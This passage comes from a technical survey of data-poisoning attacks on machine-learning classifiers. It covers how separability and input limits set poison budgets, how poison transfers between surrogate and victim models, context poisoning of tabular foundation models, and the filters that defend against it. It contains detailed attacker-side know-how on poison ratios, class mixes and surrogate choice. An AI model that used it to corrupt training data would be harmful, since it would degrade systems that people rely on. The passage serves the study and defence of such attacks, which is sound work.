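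The idea behind δ would be easy to extend. An attacker could move the clean weights until overall accuracy falls by, say, ten points, rather than until one input changes class, and then calculate τ for the new weights. Lu and colleagues already do something similar when they use parameter corruption to find targets. Repeating the calculation for different directions, each aimed at a different set of classes, would rank possible attacks with little compute. The weights would need the same overall length in each case, because shrinking them lowers τ without changing a linear model's predictions.

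## Why does the same poison ratio ruin one dataset and barely affect another?

At a poison ratio of 3%, the strongest known attacks raise the error of an undefended linear support vector machine by about 32 points on Enron emails, but by only 2.4 points on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7. These results come from *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which tested four attacks: the influence, KKT and min-max attacks and a 2020 attack that adds one poisoned example at a time. On any one dataset the four mostly did similar damage, so the data seem to matter more than the choice between these attacks. Suya and colleagues propose that the damage depends on how far apart the classes are, how widely each one spreads, and how extreme a poisoned input may be.

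### Separability, spread and constraint size

A linear classifier with weights w gives each input x a score w·x, to which it adds a constant. Suya and colleagues calculate three quantities from the clean model's scores:

- Projected separability (Sep) is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- Projected standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of a score from its own class's average.
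- Projected constraint size (Size) is the highest score that any permitted input can have, minus the lowest.

Doubling a classifier's weights doubles the gap between the classes' average scores (Sep), the standard deviation of scores within each class (SD), and the range of scores that permitted inputs can have (Size), without changing any predictions. The comparison therefore uses the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. Suppose the two classes have average scores of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and permitted inputs can score anywhere from −10 to 10. Sep/SD is then 4 and Sep/Size is 0.2. Few clean points lie near the boundary when Sep/SD is high, and poison cannot lie much further out than ordinary data when Sep/Size is high.

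The constraint size also gives an upper limit on the damage. The victim chooses the weights with the lowest loss on the mixed data, so that loss cannot exceed what the clean model would have on the same data. With the hinge loss, a misclassified point always costs at least 1. The error after any attack is therefore at most

$$L_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,(1 + \text{Size})$$

where L_clean is the clean model's average loss on clean data. With a clean loss of 0.05, a size of 5 and a ratio of 3%, no attack can push the error above 0.05 + 0.03 × 6 = 23%. On real data the limit is loose. Even after searching for the weights that made it tightest, Suya and colleagues got about 20% for the digits 1 and 7, where the best attack reached 3.6%.

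### A one-dimensional example

The best possible attack is known exactly for one simple case. Each class follows a normal distribution along a single feature, and the classes are equally common and have the same standard deviation σ. The classifier multiplies the feature by a weight of either +1 or −1 and adds a constant that can take any value. Poisoned inputs must lie between −u and u. The best poison consists of positive-labeled points at −u and negative-labeled points at u, in some proportion. It either shifts the decision boundary or reverses the classifier.

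Take class averages at −m and m. Each poison costs the original classifier 1 + u and the reversed one nothing, while reversing raises the average clean loss by some amount D. Training therefore reverses the classifier when

$$\varepsilon\,(1+u) \ge D, \qquad D = f(1+m) - f(1-m), \qquad f(t) = t\,\Phi(t/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(t/\sigma)$$

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, and φ is its density. This is the loss bound from the second section, with the extra clean loss on one side and the most each poisoned example can contribute on the other. The error after a reversal is 100% minus the clean error. Without a reversal, the boundary shifts until the clean points inside the margin balance the poison.

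Their formulas give these results for a 3% ratio:

| Class averages | σ | Sep/SD | Clean error | Error if u = 10 | Error if u = 60 | Smallest u that allows a reversal |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ±1 | 1 | 2 | 15.87% | 15.93% | 84.13% | 52.7 |
| ±1 | 1/3 | 6 | 0.135% | 0.139% | 0.139% | 61.2 |
| ±3 | 1 | 6 | 0.135% | 0.319% | 0.319% | 132.1 |

When inputs can reach 60, the same 3% poison ratio ruins the pair of classes that overlap but barely affects the other two pairs. Moving the classes apart helps much more than narrowing them, because it raises a reversed classifier's loss on clean data much more.

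When inputs can only reach 10, no attack succeeds in any row, and the error rises most for the classes that are furthest apart, by 0.18 points against 0.07 for the overlapping ones. Because so few clean examples of the well-separated classes lie near the boundary, 3% poison can shift it by 0.5, against 0.08 for the overlapping classes. In this model, good separation keeps the final error low but does not always make the increase smaller.

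Fixing the size of the weight also prevents attackers from shrinking it, which real attackers can do to make a bad model easier to reach. When Suya and colleagues let the weight vary in simulations with 10,000 training points, the error rose steadily with u once u was large enough, and it rose faster when the classes overlapped more. Very extreme poisons force the victim to use a smaller weight. This brings the clean scores closer together, so a slight shift of the boundary misclassifies more clean points.

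### How well the ratios explain real results

The next table is for linear support vector machines at a 3% poison ratio. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of emails closest to the clean boundary.

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase in error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
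| MNIST, 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Either ratio sorts the datasets into the same three groups as the attack results do, but clean error does not. Filtered Enron has the lowest clean error in the table and the largest increase in error, while Adult has by far the highest clean error and an increase of only about 3 points.

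This is good evidence, but weaker than seven separate datasets would provide, since three of the seven rows come from MNIST and two from Enron. Adult fits only because Suya and colleagues calculated its ratios from points that the clean model classifies correctly. With all test points included, its Sep/SD drops to 1.45, close to Enron's. They argue that points the model already gets wrong cannot add to the increase, which is reasonable, but the choice matters a great deal for Adult. The Dogfish figure covers training and test images together, because the attack had overfitted the test images. On the test images alone, the error reached 31.8%.

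Two experiments on the digits 1 and 7 come closer to showing cause and effect. In the first, Suya and colleagues let poisoned pixels exceed the normal maximum brightness and left the clean data unchanged. Poisoning raised the error by 3.6 points at twice the normal range, 7.8 at five times, and 15.6 at ten times. In the second, they replaced up to 30% of the data, all far from the boundary, with copies of points near it. The increase in error from poisoning grew from 2.4 to 8.1 points, while the clean error stayed near 1%. But this change lowered both Sep/SD and Sep/Size, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

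The features a classifier uses matter as much as the raw data. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from pretrained networks. Better networks gave higher Sep/SD and Sep/Size ratios, and poisoning increased error less. The correlation between the increase in error and each ratio was −0.98. When the pretraining data had no trucks or ships, the correlation weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size.

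The ratios are less useful for comparing different kinds of model. They correctly predicted that CIFAR-10 would be easier to poison than MNIST when both were classified with similar small convolutional networks. They also predicted that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 would be harder to poison than the small network on MNIST, but the ResNet-18's error rose more, by 13.7 points compared with 9.6.

### Counting the poisons for each part of a dataset

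Vulnerability also varies inside a dataset. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* counts how many poisons it takes to make a linear support vector machine fail on one group of examples. The method has four steps:

1. Divide a two-dimensional artificial dataset into 16 clusters and take the negative examples in one of them.
2. Generate several models that misclassify the whole group, and choose the one with the lowest loss on the clean data as the target.
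3. Add poisons one at a time with the 2020 attack of Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues.
4. Stop when the victim misclassifies at least half of the group's test points, and record the number of poisons.

The experiment repeated this on many datasets that differed in the distance between the classes and the amount of random label noise. When the clean model was inaccurate, nearly every group was easy to attack, but when it was accurate, the number of poisons needed varied widely. A group at the edge of its class needed few poisons, because the boundary could shift past it without misclassifying much else. One group in the middle of its class needed more than 800, because any straight boundary that misclassified it would also misclassify many of its neighbours.

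The best predictor of the number of poisons needed was how much the target model's loss on clean data exceeded the clean model's. This difference is also the numerator of the loss bound. Group size had no clear relationship with the number of poisons.

On Adult, the study formed 4,338 groups by combining up to three attributes, such as education and type of work, and excluded the 1,602 on which the clean model already failed. Making the model misclassify low-income people who had never married took 1,490 poisoned examples, while low-income divorced craft and repair workers took 281. The clean model had classified both groups perfectly. These counts come from one attack and are not minimums, but a fivefold difference within one dataset suggests that a single poison ratio describes even that dataset poorly.

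### One attack on eight datasets

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) is the most recent comparison across datasets. The attacker adds poisoned examples amounting to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the clean training data, split evenly between the two labels. The attacker then adjusts their features, within the range of the training data, to raise the victim model's loss on clean examples. For each of five random splits of the data, Costa and colleagues ran a local search from five starting points and kept the best result.

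Besides accuracy, they report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ab - cd}{\sqrt{(a+c)(a+d)(b+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here a and b are the numbers of positive and negative examples the model classifies correctly, c is the number of negatives it labels positive, and d is the number of positives it labels negative. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that is always wrong scores −1. A model that gives every input the same label scores 0 by convention, however common that class is.

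| Dataset | Larger class | Accuracy drop at 5% (points) | Accuracy drop at 20% (points) | MCC drop at 5% | MCC drop at 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spambase (spam) | 61% | 26.0 | 26.7 | 0.667 | 0.769 |
| College (types of university) | 73% | 14.4 | 18.5 | 0.441 | 0.774 |
| Banknote (forgeries) | 56% | 13.2 | 28.7 | 0.270 | 0.596 |
| OJ (shoppers' choice of brand) | 61% | 3.5 | 9.3 | 0.077 | 0.210 |
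| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 64% | 2.7 | 9.9 | 0.067 | 0.276 |
| fgl (glass fragments) | 68% | 1.5 | 17.1 | 0.049 | 0.692 |
| Biopsy (breast tumours) | 65% | 1.4 | 9.9 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Smarket (stock market direction) | 52% | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.004 | −0.025 |

At a poison ratio of 5%, accuracy drops by about one point on some datasets and by as much as 26 on others. As the ratio rises, almost all of Spambase's loss occurs at the first step, Banknote loses accuracy at every step, and the glass data lose little at 5% but 12.7 points at 10%. Accuracy alone doesn't show all the damage. On College, at ratios of 15% or more, accuracy falls by about 18 points, but the MCC falls almost to zero, which means the model's predictions are almost unrelated to the true labels.

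Smarket's clean model was right only 51.2% of the time, so poisoning could hardly lower its accuracy. Results on Smarket therefore can't show whether a model is robust to poisoning, but a study that reported only accuracy drops could easily mistake it for the most robust dataset.

Costa and colleagues decline to infer a general rule from these results. They suggest that the distance of clean points from the boundary, the sensitivity of the weights and the freedom to combine features in unusual ways might all contribute, but they measured none of these. They also used the same penalty on large weights for every dataset while summing the loss over examples, which complicates the comparison. Relative to the average loss, the penalty was more than 20 times as strong for the 64 glass fragments in training as for Spambase's 1,380 emails.

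Spambase's collapse fits Suya and colleagues' theory. Its features are mostly word frequencies, and a few unusual emails probably set their upper limits, so poisoned examples could lie far from most of the data. Calculating Sep/Size for all eight datasets would be an easy test of this explanation.

### Is 10–15% the right amount of poison?

In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2025) call 10–15% the most effective poisoning level. They flipped randomly chosen labels in four network-security datasets of 1,367 to 692,703 records and trained six kinds of classifier. Performance changed little at 5% but dropped suddenly between 10% and 15%. They consider 25% too conspicuous.

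The loss in accuracy depended on the dataset and the classifier. With 15% of labels flipped, a decision tree lost about 15 points on the UNSW-NB15 dataset, while a random forest lost 8.5 points on UNSW-NB15 and 5.2 on BotDroid. The table shows accuracy drops, in points, for a classifier that takes a vote among the five most similar training examples.

| Dataset | 10% flipped | 15% flipped | 25% flipped |
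|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BotDroid | 0.0 | 6.8 | 26.0 |
| CTU-13 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 21.4 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 21.5 |

The damage at 25% is three to four times the damage at 15%, so it does not peak in the recommended range. The recommendation is a compromise between damage and the risk of discovery. Paracha and colleagues judge that risk from the fall in performance, without testing whether a defender would notice. The damage also depends on the victim classifier's settings. On CIC-IDS-2017, flipping 15% of labels lowered performance by almost 11 points when the classifier used three neighbours and by half a point when it used 15.

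The 10–15% range therefore describes random flips against a few simple classifiers and cannot be a general rule. Optimised poison ruined the Enron classifier at 3% and the Spambase classifier at 5%, and raising the Spambase ratio to 15% did almost no further damage. But fixed-rule label flips at a ratio of 100% lowered the accuracy of two MNIST networks by only about a tenth of a point, and perturbing 20% of CIFAR-10 hardly affects a network.

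### Do more classes help, and does imbalance hurt?

In a related study, *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack*, the same researchers (Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, 2024) flipped the labels of the examples furthest from a surrogate model's decision boundaries. They used IRIS (170 flowers in three classes, by their count), ISIC (603 skin-lesion records in four classes) and MNIST (70,000 digits in ten classes). They conclude that accuracy falls less when there are more classes, and that an imbalanced dataset makes poisoning worse.

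Decision trees fit the first rule. With 25% of labels flipped, they lost 31.6 points on IRIS, 17.9 on ISIC and 15.2 on MNIST. But a three-nearest-neighbour classifier does not. With 15% of labels flipped, it lost 13.2 points on IRIS, 8.7 on MNIST and only 4.6 on ISIC, even though ISIC has fewer than half as many classes as MNIST.

The three datasets also differ in size, features and noise, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the number of classes. The IRIS results are especially uncertain because the test set is so small that one flower changes accuracy by about two percentage points. One of the published tables also contains an error. For votes among 5, 10 and 15 neighbours, all twelve accuracies listed for MNIST are identical to those the 2025 study lists for CTU-13. The error is probably in the MNIST table, because its figures for three neighbours do not fit the rest.

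More classes could plausibly help against scattered flips. Under the voting rule described earlier, evenly spread false labels win only when they exceed two-thirds of a class's labels with three classes, or 90% with ten, but an attacker can remove that advantage by flipping them all to one wrong label. For added poison, more classes could hurt in theory, because the proven threshold τ(c) falls as the number of classes rises. On MNIST at a 3% ratio, an attack on all ten digits raised a support vector machine's error by 8.0 points despite a filter, according to Suya and colleagues, or by 6.2 on the figures given earlier. The best attacks on unfiltered pairs of digits raised it by 2.4 to 6.6 points. A ten-digit task includes every difficult pair, so adding easy digits doesn't necessarily make it safer.

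The evidence on imbalance is weaker still, because ISIC is the only clearly imbalanced dataset of the three. About 76% of its training records belong to the largest class and 2% to the smallest. A random forest lost about 26 points on ISIC when 25% of labels were false, but no experiment repeated the attack on a balanced version. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because it hardly changes when a model stops recognising a rare class, such as the trucks in *Poisoned Acoustics*.

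The eight datasets of Costa and colleagues show no clear relationship between imbalance and damage either. College, the most imbalanced, was among the worst affected. But Banknote, where the larger class makes up only 56% of the data, lost the most accuracy at 20%, while Biopsy, where that class makes up 65%, lost about a third as much.

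## Does a poison set designed on one model work on another?

An attacker who cannot inspect the victim model has to use a surrogate model to decide what the poisoned examples should look like and how many to add under each label. Examples that severely degrade the surrogate may not harm the victim. The poison ratio and class mix that worked best on the surrogate might also be wrong for the victim, even if the attacker could design new examples for it. Most experiments test only whether the examples transfer.

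In the red and blue example from the first section, 19 red-labeled points at x = 4 reversed a logistic regression model and 18 did not. The same numbers apply to a linear support vector machine with a single weight, because both losses weight every example equally at w = 0. A decision tree trained on the same data would add a split between the blue points and the poison, predict red beyond it, and still classify all fifty clean points correctly, however many poisons lay at x = 4. But if 26 red-labeled points were placed exactly on top of the 25 blue ones, they would outnumber them, and the tree would classify every blue point as red. Reversing the logistic model from that position takes 51 poisons.

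### Gradient size, alignment and variability

The most detailed account of why poison carries over comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* They consider an attacker who moves one poisoned input a short distance r to raise the loss on clean validation data. The attacker follows the surrogate's gradient, ĝ, which is the rate at which the surrogate's validation loss after retraining changes with each feature of the poisoned input. If g is the same gradient for the victim, the victim's validation loss rises by approximately

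$$\Delta L \approx r\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert} = r\,\lVert g\rVert\,\cos(\hat g, g)$$

This formula supplies two of their three measures:

- The size of the input gradient, ‖g‖, is a property of the victim alone. It limits the damage that any small move can do.
- Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between ĝ and g. It is the fraction of that maximum damage that an attacker using the surrogate achieves.
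- The variability of the loss landscape is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the surrogate trains on different samples from the same source. If it is high, the attacker may find a weakness that exists only in one sample.

Suppose the victim's gradient has length 2 and the attacker moves the input by 0.1. An attacker who knows the victim model can raise its loss by 0.2. An attacker using a surrogate with an alignment of 0.5 raises it by 0.1, and with an alignment of zero the move does not raise the loss.

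Model complexity, or a model's capacity to fit its training data, influences all three factors. Stronger regularisation lowers complexity, and less complex models tend to have smaller gradients and losses that vary less. Demontis and colleagues warn that comparing complexity makes sense only between versions of the same algorithm. The formula is a linear approximation, and real poison points may move too far for it to be accurate. An attacker also cannot measure alignment without access to the victim model.

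### Eight surrogates and thirteen victims

Demontis and colleagues ran their main poisoning test on MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9. The victim had 500 clean training images, and the attacker added up to 125 poisoned ones, equal to 25% of the clean set or 20% of the combined set. They designed poison on weakly and strongly regularised versions of four classifiers: linear support vector machines (SVMs), SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, logistic regression, and ridge classifiers, which fit the labels by regularised least squares. They then tested each poison set on these eight models, two random forests and three neural networks.

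The table gives the test error in percent for some of the pairs at a 20% poison share, averaged over ten random data splits. The forest's trees have no depth limit, and the fully connected network has no regularisation.

| Poison designed on | Linear SVM, weak regularisation | Linear SVM, strong regularisation | RBF SVM, weak regularisation | Random forest | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
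|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No poison | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The victim itself | 34 | 9 | 37 | – | – | – |
| Linear SVM, weak | 29 | 6 | 15 | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| Logistic regression, strong | 40 | 26 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| RBF SVM, weak | 37 | 5 | 42 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Poison designed on strongly regularised logistic regression did more harm to both linear machines than poison designed on those machines. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother surrogate helps the search avoid poor local solutions. So the strongly regularised machine's 9% error reflects both a weak attack and a robust model. The same logistic poison had no effect on the convolutional network, and no surrogate noticeably raised the forest's error. Forests and networks may have enough capacity to fit a few odd images without changing their other predictions, as the tree does in the red and blue example.

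The poison share needed to degrade one classifier is a poor guide to the share needed for another, even when both use the same algorithm. For two linear support vector machines trained on the same digits, attacks designed for each machine with a 5% poison share raised the weakly regularised machine's error to 30%, but the strongly regularised one's to only 6%. Increasing the share to 20% raised the second machine's error to just 9%.

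How well a surrogate's poison transfers also depends on the dataset. Demontis and colleagues repeated the test on face photographs, using 300 images to train classifiers to distinguish one person from five others. At a 20% share, poison from the strongly regularised logistic surrogate raised the unregularised network's error from 16% to 33%, compared with a rise of only one percentage point on digits. The forest's error rose from 21% to 30%.

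Gradient alignment explains only part of this. On both datasets, its correlation with the ratio of the error caused by the surrogate's poison to the error caused by poison designed on the victim was 0.31, so it accounted for about a tenth of the variation. The poison share was 10% for the digits and 20% for the faces. For attacks on the test inputs of an Android malware detector, the corresponding correlation was 0.69. Variability explained the transfer of poisoning no better. On the digits, the more variable support vector machines made better surrogates.

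Demontis and colleagues advise an attacker to find out how strongly the victim is regularised and train a surrogate to match. Strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates were exceptions in their results, doing well against linear victims of every kind. The advice is about how to design individual examples. The tests varied the models and the amount of poison, but not how the poison was divided between the two digits.

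### An attacker who is wrong about one thing

Koh and colleagues changed one piece of the attacker's knowledge at a time. They again attacked the linear support vector machine trained on filtered Enron emails, with a 3% poison ratio.

They first withheld the test emails, so the attacker had to raise the error on the clean training data and hope that this would also raise the test error. The last column shows how much of the increase over the clean error of 2.9% remained.

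| Attack | Error when the attacker knows the test data | Error when it does not | Share of the increase kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 52% |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% | 69% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 77% |

The influence attack weakened the most because it adjusts the poison directly to raise the loss on the specific test emails, while the other two attacks use those emails mainly to choose their target parameters. Koh and colleagues expect that a separate set of validation emails would have worked better for the attacker than the training data.

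Koh and colleagues also varied the victim's regularisation from a tenth to ten times the strength the attacker expected. Against a filter that removes examples far from their class's average, the min-max attack still caused 22% error at the weakest regularisation, while the error from the influence attack fell below 10%. In general, error rose as regularisation grew stronger, the opposite of what Demontis and colleagues found. Koh and colleagues reason that a heavily regularised model cannot fit both the clean data and a few poisons well, so errors on the clean data increase.

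They attribute the disagreement to Demontis and colleagues using no filter and having few training examples relative to the number of features. The second difference looks too small to matter much, since Enron has 4,137 emails for 5,116 features and the digits had 500 images for 784 pixels. The filter or the way each attack places its poison seems a more likely cause. Until someone tests these separately, an attacker cannot assume that a more strongly regularised victim needs either more poison or less.

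Finally, Koh and colleagues changed how the victim trained. In one test, it made a single pass of stochastic gradient descent (small updates, one batch of examples at a time) instead of finding the exact minimum. In another, it used logistic loss instead of hinge loss. All three attacks remained effective against four of the five filters. The fifth, which discards examples that the model fits badly, greatly reduced the damage. Poison that barely passes this kind of filter on the surrogate can be caught when the model is slightly different. The attacker could leave a wider safety margin, but the poison would then do less damage.

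### The same label flips on different algorithms

Random label flips are not designed on a surrogate model, so they isolate the effect of the percentage of labels flipped. If a given percentage had a similar effect on every model, experiments with random flips would show it.

Khan and Abusaqer applied the same three rates of random flips to three classifiers. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points.

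| Dataset | Labels flipped | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Random forest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 5% | 2.40 | 2.75 | 0.55 |
| | 10% | 4.15 | 3.55 | 0.35 |
| | 20% | 7.05 | 4.95 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 1.90 | 5.15 | 0.70 |
| | 10% | 3.20 | 6.60 | 0.60 |
| | 20% | 5.00 | 6.00 | 0.20 |

The forest hardly changed, while each linear model lost several points. Which linear model lost more depended on the dataset and, on MNIST, on the flip rate. Half a point is ten of the 2,000 test images. With one random seed, the differences within the forest column are too small to be meaningful.

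Bhargava and Stamp (2025) found almost the reverse ranking for malware in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*. They trained ten models to sort 8,054 malicious programs into seven families, and flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels in each family at random. The random forest was among the most accurate models on clean data, at about 98% or better, but its accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the flips increased to 60%, and they judged it the least robust model. The support vector machine started at about 96% and barely changed until more than 60% of labels were flipped. Its accuracy dropped only a little more at 70% but collapsed at higher rates.

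The late collapse roughly fits the voting rule from the section on neural networks. With seven classes, evenly spread false labels outnumber the true one only when more than six-sevenths of a class, or 86%, are wrong. A small fully connected network did slightly better than the support vector machine. (Bhargava and Stamp say in one place that they flipped labels in the test set, but the flat curves make sense only if the flips were in the training data, as their description of the experiments says.)

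Closely related models also behaved differently. Three of the ten build a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The original method, gradient boosting, was about as robust as the fully connected network, but two faster variants, XGBoost and LightGBM, were only slightly more robust than the forest. The convolutional networks were fragile too, but they received the programs as images while the other models received weighted counts of instructions, so the input format could be the reason.

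Forests were the most robust models on clothing and digits but the least robust on malware, and neither study explains why. The studies used different data and different forest settings, and neither varied the settings. A forest also lost 8.5 points to 15% flips on one of the network-security datasets in the previous section. Any claim that forests tolerate a given level of poison therefore needs to specify the dataset.

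### Models that read examples as context

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model for tables of data, are not retrained on the victim's data. They learn in advance, from a huge variety of tables, how to make predictions from labeled rows. The user then supplies some labeled rows along with the rows to be classified, and the model uses the labeled rows as context without changing its weights. The reachability threshold τ has no direct meaning for these models, because it is a condition on where training converges.

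An attacker can still corrupt the context. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues tested this on two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). They gave each model 2,000 rows describing network connections, half of them attacks, and relabeled some of the attacks as benign. They then measured accuracy on 1,000 untouched rows, averaged over five trials.

| Poison fraction | TabPFN-2.5 accuracy | TabICL accuracy |
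|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 99.92% | 99.10% |
| 10% | 99.64% | 99.22% |
| 20% | 98.90% ± 0.34 | 88.24% ± 7.32 |

The two models differ by less than a point at 10% and by more than ten points at 20%, so an attacker who tested only up to 10% would have missed the gap. TabICL's results at 20% also varied widely, with some trials far worse than others. In the same study's backdoor tests, the fraction is a share of the whole context. If that is also true here, 20% means that 400 of the 1,000 attack rows had false labels, and most of those rows were still labeled correctly.

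Nassiri and colleagues also tried an attack that fills up to 20% of the context with unaltered, correctly labeled rows that lie close to the opposite class, taking equal numbers from each class. This caused no systematic loss of accuracy.

The study also ran XGBoost, a conventional model, but trained it on clean labels for the label-flipping test. The results therefore cannot show whether a model is more or less vulnerable when it reads examples as context than when it trains on them. The study also did not design poisoned rows on a conventional model and then place them in a foundation model's context.

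### Frozen feature extractors

Many image classifiers use a frozen network, pretrained on a large collection, to turn each image into a list of features. The victim trains only a linear layer on top, called the head. The poison therefore affects a linear model, but the theory for linear classifiers may not carry over, because the attacker has to supply images and the frozen network determines which features an image can produce.

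*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested Gradient Canceling on this arrangement. The extractors included a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 without labels, a ResNet-50 pretrained similarly on ImageNet, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. In each case the attacker knew the extractor and designed new poison for it. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points, first with unlimited pixel values and then with the poison kept within the normal pixel range and close to real images.

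| Extractor | Poison | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | Unlimited | 29.54 | 36.06 | 36.56 | 36.56 |
| | Realistic | 2.50 | 2.66 | 9.41 | 14.38 |
| ResNet-50 | Unlimited | 39.35 | 40.19 | 42.99 | 43.55 |
| | Realistic | 4.40 | 5.59 | 13.51 | 16.98 |
| Vision transformer | Unlimited | 40.12 | 42.30 | 44.66 | 46.49 |
| | Realistic | 4.28 | 5.99 | 13.12 | 17.66 |

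The ResNet-50 and the transformer have very different designs, yet their drops are within about three points of each other at every ratio, and within one point for realistic poison. This is the best evidence in these studies that a rule about size can carry over between architectures. The evidence is narrow, though, because the attack, the linear head and the image collection all stay the same.

Limiting the images to realistic pixel values matters far more than the choice between the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 extractors. Without that limit, nearly all the damage occurs at a poisoning ratio of 3%, but the poisoned images have values about 100 times the normal size for the ResNet-18 and 290 times for the ResNet-50. When the limit is applied, most of the damage occurs after the ratio passes 10%. An attacker who used unlimited images to decide how much poison to use would therefore add far too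 little when using realistic ones.

Lu and colleagues then divided the attack into stages:

1. Choose target parameters for the head.
2. Find features that would make training produce them, treating the features as if the attacker could add them directly.
3. Adjust real images until the extractor turns them into something close to those features.

The second stage worked almost perfectly. At a poisoning ratio of 3%, the poisoned features lowered accuracy by 36.61 points with the ResNet-18. The third stage lost most of this effect because images that stayed close to real ones did not produce the required features, so the extractor limits the attack, not the linear head. With the setting that kept pixel values in the normal range, accuracy fell by 6.30 points.

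With the ResNet-50, the same setting produced a much larger drop of 21.53 points, but 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images, about an eighth, had abnormally large pixel values. When Lu and colleagues removed those images, the drop shrank to 7.21 points. Those images had caused about two-thirds of the original drop, so the number of poisoned images alone is a poor measure of this attack's strength.

Perturbation attacks also weaken when the feature extractor is frozen. Error-minimising perturbations on every CIFAR-10 image left a ResNet-18 trained from random weights with 19.93% accuracy. A pretrained network with all its weights trainable reached 68.79%, and one with a frozen extractor reached 82.16%, against 89.71% on clean images. A frozen extractor cannot learn new features that detect the perturbations, which is probably why the perturbations reduce its accuracy less.

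### What carries over to another architecture

A poison ratio measured on one model is a reasonable first guess for another only if the two have similar algorithms, regularisation and input features, and the attacker works under the same limits. When any of these changes, a small test on a surrogate can be wrong by tens of points in either direction. The TabICL and support vector machine results also changed in steps, so a budget that did nothing to the surrogate might be just below a level at which the victim fails.

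There is less reason to trust a class mix. The two-point theorem covers both linear support vector machines and logistic regression, but the two losses can require different mixes even for the same data and target weights. In the earlier example with 1,000 clean examples and 30 poisons, 40 positive and 26 negative clean examples lay inside the margin, and a mix of 22 negative and 8 positive poisons balanced the intercept. With logistic loss, the clean examples outside the margin push on the intercept as well. Suppose there are 560 positive and 374 negative ones, with an average weighting factor of 0.1, and that the factor is 0.5 for the examples inside the margin and for the poisons. The clean data then push the intercept up by

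$$0.5 \times (40 - 26) + 0.1 \times (560 - 374) = 25.6$$

The 22 to 8 mix pushes it down by only 7. Even 30 negative poisons would push it down by only 15, so no mix of 30 poisons at this strength could hold the target in place.

Koh and colleagues' poison still did harm when they moved it from a hinge-loss model to a logistic-loss model, though it missed its target. They kept the original class split, so nobody knows whether a different split would have done more damage to the logistic-loss model. Training a second model on the poison sets from the KKT attack's seven splits would show whether the splits rank in the same order for both models, and would take little extra work.

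The gap in evidence is wider for neural networks. Demontis and colleagues designed poison on simple surrogates and tested it on networks because, at the time, they knew of no efficient way to design availability poison on a network itself. TGDA and Gradient Canceling now do this, but in the experiments described so far, the attacker knows the victim's architecture. A basic test would be to design one poison set on a ResNet-18, train a vision transformer on it, and repeat this with the same number of poisoned images but several different class mixes.

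## How do defences change the size and class mix an attacker needs?

Most of the classifiers described so far were trained on all the data they received. A defence can raise the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs by rejecting the most damaging inputs or by limiting how much any one example can change the result. It can also change which class mix works best for the attacker, because many defences set a separate limit for each label.

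### Five filters

A filter scores each training example for how unusual it looks and discards the highest scorers before training. Koh and colleagues tested five, each set to remove 5% of the examples with each label:

- The class-centre filter uses an example's distance from the average of all examples with the same label.
- The slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages.
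- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the examples it fits worst.
- The nearest-neighbour filter uses the distance to an example's fifth-nearest neighbour.
- The singular-vector filter finds a few directions that account for most of the variation in the data, and removes examples that lie far outside them.

In the red and blue example from the first section, a filter can raise the number of poisons the attacker needs from 19 to 151. Suppose the victim knows the true class averages, −1.5 and 1.5, and rejects any point more than 2 away from the average for its labeled class. Red-labeled poison can then reach only x = 0.5 instead of 4, so each point contributes 0.25 to the gradient at w = 0 instead of 2. If the limit is 1.5 or less, red-labeled poison cannot cross to the blue side, and no number of poisons will reverse the weight.

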